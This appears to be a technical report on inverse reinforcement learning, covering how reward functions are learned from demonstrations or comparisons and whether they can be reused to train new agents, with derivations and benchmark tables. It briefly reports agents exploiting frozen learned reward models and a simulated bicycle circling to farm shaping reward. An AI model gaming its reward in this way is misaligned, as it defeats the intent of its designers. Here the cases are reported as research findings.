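# Learning reward functions from agent behaviour and reusing them to train other agents

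## What a learned reward function is and why one would reuse it

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Engineers usually write this function by hand, which is hard to do well for many tasks. They can instead learn it from data about behaviour, typically by fitting a neural network to recordings of someone doing the task or to people's judgements about which of two attempts went better. They can then use the network to train other agents, on the assumption that it represents the task. Researchers have studied these methods, and whether that assumption holds, since the late 1990s.

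Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the subject with a driver joining a busy motorway from a slip road. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states are the possible situations, described by the positions and speeds of the driver's car and the cars around it. The actions are what she can do, such as brake, hold her speed or accelerate. The dynamics, written T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, so they account for the grip of the road and the reactions of other drivers. The reward function R assigns a number to each state, to each state and action, or to each transition from s through a to s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes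 next depend only on the present state and action.

The agent tries to maximise the return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 today.

A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Its value V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

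A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

A positive advantage means that the action beats the policy's average in that state, counting all later reward. Braking hard on the slip road may reduce the immediate reward slightly and still have a large positive advantage, because it prevents a crash two seconds later. Because the advantage includes later reward, it depends on the environment's dynamics, while the reward describes only the current step. Much of the trouble with learned rewards comes from learning something like an advantage when one wanted the reward.

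A strictly optimal policy picks only the best actions, which real drivers do not do. Much of the work on learned rewards therefore uses a "soft" version of optimality, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out. The agent maximises reward plus entropy, H, a measure of how random its choice of action is:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

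The policy that does best by this standard chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its soft action-value, which counts later entropy along with later reward:

π*(a | s) ∝ exp Q_soft(s, a)

If braking has a soft action-value of 2 and holding speed, the only other option, has 1, the driver brakes about 73% of the time. The log-probability of an action is its soft advantage, log π*(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). So an observer who records how often the driver brakes is measuring advantages, and still has to infer the rewards from them.

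### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that best explains a policy or, more often, recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and looks for a policy. The practical motive for IRL is that a good reward function is hard to write by hand. For a car merging from a slip road, Arora and Doshi sketch a handwritten reward of +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to its neighbour's near the junction and −1 for one that does the opposite. This captures one aspect of a good merge but omits the gap to the car behind. Each further aspect needs its own term, and the designer has to balance the terms by trial and error, whereas recordings of real merges already contain that balance.

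Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, partly with people and animals in mind, whose rewards we cannot observe directly. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is large and even includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal. To choose among these rewards, they picked the one that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, and they expressed this choice as a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently.

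Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation. They proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward. They also said that the algorithm may never recover that reward, which is not needed to imitate the expert well. The approach became famous when researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights and used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

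Ng and Russell argue for learning a reward function, rather than copying a pilot's behaviour directly, because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi trace the point about transfer to Russell. They explain that a small change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a policy useless, with no straightforward way to repair it. The preferences behind the policy have not changed, so an agent can use them to work out new behaviour. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) adds that under new dynamics the same policy visits a different mix of states and may spend much of its time in those where it performs poorly.

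This argument is good for the true reward function but much weaker for a learned one, which is an estimate from limited data and may be wrong in those same unfamiliar states.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks, in some environments, cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms in turn and must turn the same way in both, either left or right. If always-left and always-right both earn the highest possible return, then left is optimal in the first room and right is optimal in the second, so left-then-right also earns the highest return, even though the task forbids it. Including the first turn in the state would solve the problem. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and produce one if it does. Most tasks in the literature on reuse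 are known to have a suitable reward, because the experimenters began with a reward function and hid it.

### Where the learning signal comes from

Demonstrations are the oldest source, and potentially the most plentiful. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse points out that IRL needs no human labels, so it has far more data available than methods that do. IRL does require an assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences, usually that the demonstrator is optimal apart from some noise. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no such model of human behaviour will ever be entirely right, and examine how much a small error in it can distort the inferred reward. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task.

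Comparisons relax that last requirement. A person looks at two stretches of behaviour and says which is better, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, bet that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The judge need not know which of the agent's hundred moves made the difference, since the learning algorithm has to find that out. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, describe the usual loop. The current policy acts in the environment and a program stores segments of its trajectories. A labeller, human or simulated, compares pairs of segments. The reward network then trains on the accumulated comparisons, the policy trains on the updated reward, and the cycle starts again. To turn comparisons into a reward, the method assumes the Bradley–Terry model,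 in which the probability that the labeller prefers segment σ₁ to σ₂ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(Σ r over σ₁) / [exp(Σ r over σ₁) + exp(Σ r over σ₂)]

Under the assumed model, the labeller prefers a segment with a total reward of 3 to one with a total of 1 about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the labeller's actual choices as probable as possible. McKinney and colleagues note that comparisons carry more information about the reward than demonstrations and tend to give better results where people can supply them. The results can still be poor if the labeller's choices don't follow the assumed model.

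A reward function can also be learned from the progress of the agents that train on it. An outer loop proposes a reward network, trains agents on it, measures how well they do at the real task, and changes the network so that the next agents do better. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports experiments of this kind on small control problems. Scoring the agents requires already having the real reward, so the learned one serves as a training aid. The procedure doesn't favour a network that describes the task over one that only helps agents learn it quickly.

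This report distinguishes three agents. The demonstrator is the human or machine whose behaviour the reward is learned from. The training agent learns while the reward network is still changing, and in the comparison loop it also produces the behaviour that the labeller judges. The new agent trains afterwards on the frozen reward. McKinney and colleagues call the training agent the "sampler" and the new agent the "relearner". A method may lack one of the three (pure comparison learning has no separate demonstrator), but reuse always involves a new agent, which always differs from the training agent in some way.

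### What can change between training and reuse

The smallest possible difference between the training agent and a new agent is the random seed. The algorithm and environment stay the same, but the new agent starts with fresh random weights, so it drives like a beginner. The training agent may have stopped driving that way long before the reward network was finished. The reward network therefore has to give sensible rewards in situations that beginners get into but that are rare in its later training data. When it doesn't, the result is a relearning failure, in which a reward that went with good behaviour in the training agent trains a new one badly.

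Reusing a reward function with a new learning algorithm places greater demands on it. The new algorithm explores differently, and a stronger one is better at finding high scores, including those the network gives by mistake. Leike and colleagues want a reward model that is accurate on states the agent has never visited, so that it can draw the agent towards good states and keep it away from bad ones. Some rewards still work after a change of algorithm. In the *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data* experiments, reward networks optimised with one algorithm, DDQN or TD3, also trained agents that used a variant of DDQN or the quite different PPO. In two of the environments, though, some versions of the network first produced good policies and then made them worse as training continued, which an experimenter who stopped early would have missed.

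With either of these changes the right behaviour stays the same, so a reward that amounted to "do what the demonstrator did" could still work. New dynamics can change the right behaviour, so such a reward can fail. On an icy road, for example, the driver should brake earlier and more gently than the demonstrator did. Fu and colleagues point out that the optimal policy's advantage function is a valid reward in the environment it came from, because an agent that maximises it recovers the optimal policy. But that function scores each action by its consequences on the dry road, so on ice it still favours late braking. Potential shaping, which adds terms to a reward without changing the optimal policy, can also make the reward depend on the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore test their rewards by changing the dynamics. They call a reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy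 as the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set.

A new body usually brings new dynamics, and the learned reward's inputs may not carry over to it either. For example, a reward that takes a car's pedal positions as input may have no meaning for a lorry with a trailer on the same slip road, because the lorry's controls differ. Before anyone can ask whether the reward is right, they have to find inputs that both vehicles share, such as position in the lane, and that can express the task.

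Using one reward model to train several language models, the neural networks that write text, resembles changing the seed and the algorithm together on a much larger scale, so it does not belong at the top of this ladder. The state is the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and the dynamics never change. The reward model can take any language model's output as input. But another language model starts out writing differently, and training can push it towards text unlike anything in the comparisons used to learn the reward.

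### Why reuse matters for alignment

Someone who wants one working policy in one fixed environment does not need a reusable reward function. McKinney and colleagues concede that this person can keep the agent trained alongside the reward and discard the reward. But they argue that the method should then not be described as learning a reward function, because a reward that works only for that agent has not captured the intended task. At most, the method is a way of learning a policy from preferences, with the reward network as an aid during training. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish between purposes. An inferred reward used for imitation only has to help the imitator, while one used to find out what a person wants has to match that person's actual preferences as closely as possible.

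Leike and colleagues give the reason to want the second kind. They define alignment as getting agents to behave as their users intend, and they propose separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Developers could then examine the objective apart from the behaviour, and could substitute a more capable agent as algorithms improve. Both benefits require the reward to capture the user's intention by itself. If part of that intention is met only because the training agent happens never to try certain things, a developer who inspects the reward sees only part of the objective, and one who replaces the agent loses the rest.

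Skalse's essay adds that reward maximisation, or something closely analogous to it, is the only way of specifying goals that is not inherently limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players may end up slightly better than any of them, but it needs something to maximise if it is to invent new strategies and outclass them. An agent that invents new strategies also reaches situations that no demonstrator encountered, where there is the least data to support a reward inferred from behaviour.

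Retraining is an imperfect test of a learned reward, though, because a new agent can fail even when the reward is correct. The reward may come too rarely, or the agent may explore too little. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap, and say that a reward model might need tailoring to a particular agent's weaknesses, for example to steer it away from unsafe states. Such tailoring helps that agent learn but makes the reward a less accurate description of the task. So a new agent's poor result counts against the learned reward only if the same agent does well when trained on the true one.

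Leike and colleagues also give a reason not to freeze rewards. In early experiments, agents learned to exploit frozen reward models, whereas continuing feedback lets the user close each loophole as the agent finds it. This seems sensible for training a single agent, but it doesn't make the reward reusable, since a reward that needs fresh corrections for every new agent does not yet express what the user wants.

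## Fitting a neural reward function to demonstrations

Most modern methods treat inferring a reward from demonstrations as a statistical problem. A reward function and an assumption about how the demonstrator acts together give every possible trajectory a probability. The methods adjust the reward function until the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed this approach in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose their routes.

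Taxi drivers don't always take the best route, so usually no reward function, apart from trivial ones such as zero everywhere, makes all their trips optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore looked for a probability distribution over routes that matches the drivers' averages on certain features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many distributions do, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those averages. It has a simple form:

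P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. If the only three routes to the airport have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, then under the model drivers take them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

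The formula needs adjusting when the outcomes of actions are partly random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain, possibly dangerous results. The usual remedy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. This is called causal entropy, and it is the bonus in the "soft" optimality described earlier.

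### The gradient of the likelihood

Let θ stand for the adjustable weights of the reward network. The log-probability of one demonstration is R_θ(τ) − log Z. Its first term is easy to differentiate. For the second, the chain rule gives

∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(R_θ(τ)) ∇R_θ(τ) = Σ P(τ) ∇R_θ(τ)

which is the average of ∇R_θ over trajectories drawn from the model itself. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore a difference between two averages:

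∇L(θ) = E_demonstrations[∇R_θ(τ)] − E_model[∇R_θ(τ)]

Training raises the reward of what the demonstrator did and lowers the reward of what the model currently expects. Suppose the drivers took the three airport routes 80%, 20% and 0% of the time, and that each route's reward can change independently. The gradient for each route is its share of the demonstrations minus its share under the model, which gives about +0.13, −0.04 and −0.09. The first two rewards settle once the shares match. The third keeps falling as long as training continues, because the model never gives that route a probability of exactly zero. The drivers avoided that route, but the data don't determine how bad it is, so its final reward depends on when training stops and how the network generalises.

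Ziebart and colleagues could compute the second average exactly for the taxi drivers. They had a complete map, with over 300,000 road segments as states, and a reward that was a weighted sum of 22 road features. They used an efficient algorithm to compute how often the model would use each segment, and fitted the weights to GPS records from 25 drivers. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed the driver took the fastest route.

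### Why the reward needs an agent trained beside it

A robot arm has no such map. Its states are continuous and its dynamics are often unknown, so nobody can add up exp(R) over every trajectory. The second average can be estimated from samples instead, but it is taken over the trajectories of a soft-optimal agent for the current reward. Producing those trajectories means solving a reinforcement learning problem that changes with each update to the reward.

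*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) keeps one policy and improves it a little between updates to the reward network, instead of solving for the soft-optimal policy afresh each time. (The paper works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Since this policy q is not yet soft-optimal, the method corrects for the difference by weighting each sampled trajectory τ by exp(R(τ))/q(τ). High-reward trajectories that the policy seldom produces get large weights. If the policy almost never produces them, the estimate depends on a few samples and becomes very noisy. The best policy to sample from is the soft-optimal one, which maximises the current reward plus entropy, so training q on the reward also improves the estimate. The method adds the demonstrations to the samples because, without them, the objective frequently diverged to infinity when the batches were small.

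This is why methods of this kind use a training agent. Its trajectories show where the reward is too high, so the methods correct the reward mainly in the states the agent visits.

The same work contains an early case of a learned reward that was hard to reuse. A PR2, a two-armed research robot, learned from 25 to 30 human demonstrations to pour almonds into a cup and to place a dish in a rack. The researchers then moved the target. On the pouring task, the robot succeeded in 84.7% of its attempts when they kept updating the reward while training the policy for the new cup position, but in 34% when they froze the reward learned earlier and trained a new policy on it. Both procedures reached 100% on the easier dish task.

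They suggest that the demonstrations covered only a small part of the possible variation and that samples from the new position supplied some of the rest. They write that the learned rewards explained the demonstrations "only locally", and for hard tasks they recommend keeping the policy and discarding the reward. Because the cup had moved, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop came from starting with a fresh agent.

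### The adversarial training loop

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real samples, such as images, from those the generator produces, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies as real. Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) that maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a GAN with a particular kind of discriminator.

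The best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is the probability of a sample in the real data and q is its probability under the generator. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator network learns this whole ratio. In IRL, the generator is a policy whose action probabilities are known, so the designer can insert q directly and the network learns only p, written as exp(R)/Z. Training this discriminator gives the same gradient as the likelihood above, and training the generator against it is the same as training the sampler.

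Judging whole trajectories works badly in practice, because the estimates are too noisy. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), Fu and colleagues therefore judge one state and action at a time. Their simplest discriminator, which places no restriction on the learned function f, is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy π and record its states and actions.
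2. Train D to give high values to state–action pairs from the demonstrations and low values to pairs from the policy. Only f changes in this step.
3. Set the reward of each recorded pair to log D − log(1 − D). The denominators cancel, which leaves f(s, a) − log π(a | s).
4. Update the policy on this reward with any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose the merging driver can either brake or hold speed in some state. The policy brakes with probability 0.25, and exp f is 0.75 for braking and 0.25 for holding speed. For braking, D = 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, and the reward is log 0.75 − log 0.25, or about 1.10. The same calculation gives holding speed a reward of about −1.10. The policy update therefore makes braking more likely. Once the policy brakes 75% of the time, D is 0.5 for both actions and both rewards are 0.

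The discriminator's update shows why f can be right while the policy is still wrong. Each demonstrated pair raises f in proportion to 1 − D, and each pair from the policy lowers it in proportion to D. If the demonstrator brakes 75% of the time and the policy 25%, and both reach this state equally often, then D for braking is 0.75 when f is right. The demonstrated pairs raise f for braking in proportion to 0.75 × 0.25, and the policy's pairs lower it in proportion to 0.25 × 0.75. These changes cancel, so f stays the same while the policy moves towards the demonstrator's behaviour.

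In step 3, −log π averages out to the policy's entropy, so the agent is training on f with an entropy bonus, and f is what one would save as the learned reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains statistically why the method copes with complex behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues chose in advance which features of the routes to match, whereas a discriminator learns the features that best separate the agent from the demonstrator and changes them as the agent improves.

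### What remains at convergence

When the policy π has become identical to the expert's policy π_E, no discriminator can do better than D = 0.5 everywhere. In the AIRL formula this requires exp f(s, a) = π_E(a | s), and so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = A(s, a)

where A is the expert's soft advantage in the training environment. The network has learned how likely the expert is to take each action.

A new agent trained on this f with the usual entropy bonus maximises the expected sum of log π_E(a | s) − log π(a | s). In any state, this difference averages at most zero over the agent's own actions, and it averages exactly zero only if the agent's action probabilities match the expert's. This holds for any dynamics, so the new agent copies the expert even after the environment has changed. Fu and colleagues saw this in some of their experiments with the unrestricted reward. To address it, they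 add a shaping term to f so that a separate network can represent the reward.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method that AIRL most resembles, leaves even less of a reward to reuse. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should learn a reward first. GAIL instead trains a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure, which records how often the expert is in each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Its discriminator is an ordinary network that takes a state and action and outputs a probability. If this is the probability that the pair came from the expert, the best discriminator outputs ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy.

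AIRL's discriminator, D, also outputs 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the expert. But AIRL calculates D from two separate parts, the learned function f and the policy's action probabilities, so f can still distinguish between actions when D is constant. GAIL's network represents only the comparison between the policy and the expert. Once they match, it gives every action the same score, so a new agent trained on the frozen network would have nothing to learn from.

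In practice, training stops before this point, but the network is still no better as a reward, because it represents whatever differences remain between the expert and one almost fully trained policy. If that policy brakes slightly too often, the network penalises braking, which would mislead a new policy that never brakes. Ho and Ermon call the discriminator a "local cost function" because it guides the policy's next update, and they don't present it as a description of the task.

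### The 2017 imitation benchmark

Fu and colleagues compared these methods on simulated control tasks, most of which involve making a jointed body move forwards. Each method received 50 demonstrations from an expert trained on the true reward. The scores below are returns under that reward, averaged over five runs, and higher is better.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
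| Discriminator on whole trajectories | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, unrestricted f | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

At the time, these scores answered doubts about whether a method that learns a reward could imitate as well as one that doesn't. But they measure the policies trained alongside the discriminators. No new agent trained on a finished reward, and the environment stayed the same, so Fu and colleagues compare this evaluation to "testing on the training set". GAIL has the best imitation score on Ant even though its discriminator at convergence is useless as a reward, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a reward is reusable.

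AIRL's result has also been hard to repeat under other conditions. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, reimplemented AIRL with a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and at most 16 demonstrations. Despite heavy tuning, it earned 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and almost none on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Its discriminator took only states as input, but that alone can't explain the failure, since a state-only version in the 2017 study earned about 70% of the expert's return on Ant. The learning algorithm, the number of demonstrations and implementation details remain possible causes.

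### Rewards designed for training from scratch

Ni and colleagues call the reward in adversarial imitation non-stationary because it changes with the policy and is meaningful only when paired with it. They designed f-IRL to learn a stationary reward, meaning that a new agent trained on it to convergence should behave like the expert.

f-IRL trains a discriminator to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the current agent does, and a separate network to represent the reward, which depends only on the state. In each round, the policy trains on the current reward, the discriminator estimates the visit ratios, and the reward network is updated to favour trajectories through states that the agent visits too rarely. The name refers to f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. The method can minimise any of them between the expert's and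 the agent's distributions of state visits.

Ni and colleagues then ran the test that the 2017 benchmark lacked, training new SAC agents on frozen rewards learned from a single demonstration. With f-IRL's rewards, these agents earned 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker2d, 102% on Half-Cheetah and 82% on Ant. With rewards from the team's implementation of maximum-entropy IRL, they earned 93%, 92%, 96% and 79%. So a reward fitted by likelihood can be reused to train a new agent, at least when the algorithm and environment stay the same, and f-IRL's choice of divergence made little difference here.

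New starting positions are harder to handle. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that likelihood training makes the reward high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else, so a new agent that starts far from those paths gets little guidance. Their task is to move a point to the centre of a plane, given four demonstrations that together form an X. The table gives the final squared distance from the goal, so lower is better.

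| | Training agent | New agent, same starts | New agent, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With guided cost learning, the agent trained alongside the reward reached the goal exactly, but a new agent trained on that reward from the same starting places ended far away. New agents trained on the rewards from AIRL and f-IRL did well from the original starting places and worse from new ones, although AIRL's result varied widely over the three runs.

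Szot and colleagues' method, BC-IRL, is named after behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly to reproduce recorded actions. BC-IRL uses the same comparison between actions to train the reward. In an inner step, the policy updates on the current reward. An outer step measures the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the demonstrator's, then backpropagates through the policy update to find how a change in the reward would have reduced that difference. The reward is therefore trained to lead a learner to the demonstrated actions, even if the learner is exploring elsewhere, and need not be high at the demonstrated states. On the point task, the learned reward was a smooth bowl centred on the goal.

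BC-IRL had a similar advantage over AIRL on a simulated Fetch robot arm that had to reach a target. When the targets came from the same region as in the 100 demonstrations, new agents trained with BC-IRL's reward succeeded 100% of the time, and those trained with AIRL's succeeded 96% of the time. When the targets came from a much larger region, the success rates were 76% and 34%. AIRL's old policy succeeded 38% of the time in the larger region without further training, so its reward was no more useful there than its policy. BC-IRL's old policy succeeded 48% of the time, well below the 76% for new agents trained with its reward.

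Part of the difference between AIRL and BC-IRL is how quickly agents learn from their rewards. On the point task, an agent given three times as much training on AIRL's reward came within 0.08 of the goal. AIRL's reward peaked near the right place but provided a poor training signal for getting there. BC-IRL's reward is easier to learn from, but that doesn't necessarily make it a more accurate description of the task. In practice, BC-IRL's outer step differentiates through only one update of the current policy, so it directly optimizes the reward to improve the training agent's next update. The new agents in these tests had the same body and used the same learning algorithm, PPO. The results therefore support reusing the reward with new starts and goals, but don't show whether it would work with a different algorithm or body.

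### Likelihood and adversarial methods since 2025

Recent papers still use the likelihood gradient. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses its loss in terms of the same two averages, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning. Earlier proofs of optimality covered only rewards that were weighted sums of features, but *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) analyses likelihood training for neural rewards.

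Much of the newer work tries to avoid the adversarial loop. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) argues that GAIL and AIRL suffer from unstable training and mode collapse, in which the policy reproduces only some of the demonstrated behaviours. Some researchers have replaced the discriminator with a diffusion model, the kind of network best known for generating images. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the loop and computes the reward only in a final stage. On a maze and a simulated kitchen, policies trained on this reward performed best or nearly best in most settings. On two harder manipulation tasks, the paper tested only whether the reward could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. This is weaker evidence, because a reward can rank finished trajectories correctly and still mislead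 an agent learning from it.

*IR$^3$* (2026), which applies IRL to language models, similarly notes that a reward can match the original on average but differ where it matters for training. The paper therefore tested its reconstructed reward by training a new policy on it, and the new policy recovered 96–99% of the original policy's improvement.

Since f converges to log π_E, a shortcut is to estimate log π_E directly by training an ordinary classifier to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This requires no adversary and no training agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts with such a classifier, then uses regression to estimate the action-values, and subtracts the expected value of what comes next to get the reward for the current step. However, log π_E measures only how much better one action is than another in a given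 state, not how good the state is. To get a single answer, the method needs a further assumption, for example that one particular action has a known reward in every state, and the reward it recovers depends on that assumption.

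## Why behaviour does not settle which reward produced it

The classification method needs its extra assumption because many reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour. Even if unlimited recordings of a demonstrator revealed the probability of every action in every state, they would only narrow the reward down to a set of candidates, so the reward is only partially identifiable. Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines data as good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. Most kinds of data are good enough for training a new agent in the same environment, but far fewer are if the environment changes.

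### The potential-shaping theorem

The best-known source of this ambiguity came out of work on guiding learners that would otherwise wander for a long time before earning any reward. Engineers often add rewards to guide them, but these additions can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle on a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100. An engineer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right now gives 2 and a move left still gives -1, so without discounting the bicycle does best by moving back and forth for ever. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards its goal but didn't punish it for heading away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

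Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this term to the reward for each transition from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position to the right, a move right gives a reward of 2 and a move left gives −4. A round trip totals −2, the same as without the potential.

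The theorem is that such a term never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Φ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, both times multiplied by γ, so it cancels. The same happens to Φ(s₂) and all the later ones. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and its first part fades to zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does on the way. The values shift accordingly:

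Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

A′(s, a) = A(s, a)

Shaping a reward with a potential function Φ lowers every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking. Skalse and colleagues show that soft action-values also shift by Φ(s), so a soft-optimal demonstrator keeps exactly the same action probabilities. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

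Shaping helps a learner most when the potential is close to the optimal value function V*. With Φ = V*, the best action in each state earns 0 on average and every other action earns less, so the learner can choose well by looking only one step ahead. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial action-value estimates come from the potential.

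The knowledge in a shaping term is about one particular environment. Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a grid where an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps needed, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. On a grid where moves fail more often, the 0.8 would be wrong, but shaping would still leave the optimal policy unchanged as long as the program computed the shaping term from the states the agent actually reached.

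### When the old environment gets stored in the reward

A learned reward often takes only the state and action as inputs. It can't compute γΦ(s′) from the actual next state, so it stores the value that term had in the training environment.

Take three states, S, X and Y, with γ = 0.9. The agent starts in S, where action a leads to X and action b leads to Y. Both X and Y are absorbing, meaning that the agent then stays there for ever. The true reward is 1 for taking a in S and 0 for everything else, so a is the right choice. Shape this reward with Φ(S) = Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 10, and record the result for each state and action:

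- a in S: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1
- b in S: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- each step in X: 0
- each step in Y: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1

Under the recorded reward, an agent that takes b gets 9 and then loses 1 at every step. With discounting, those losses come to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so b totals 0 and a totals 1, just as under the true reward. A demonstrator would therefore behave the same way whether it pursued the true reward or the recorded one.

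If the destinations are swapped, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X, the true reward doesn't change and a is still the better action. The table gives each action's reward in S, then the discounted total of the rewards that follow.

| | Original environment | Swapped, recorded reward kept | Swapped, shaping recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| b | 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

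A new agent trained on the recorded reward chooses b. Before the swap, the 9 for taking b offset the cost of staying in Y. After the swap, b still earns the 9 but no longer incurs that cost, while a now incurs it with nothing to offset it. If the program instead recomputes the shaping from the new transitions, the agent chooses a.

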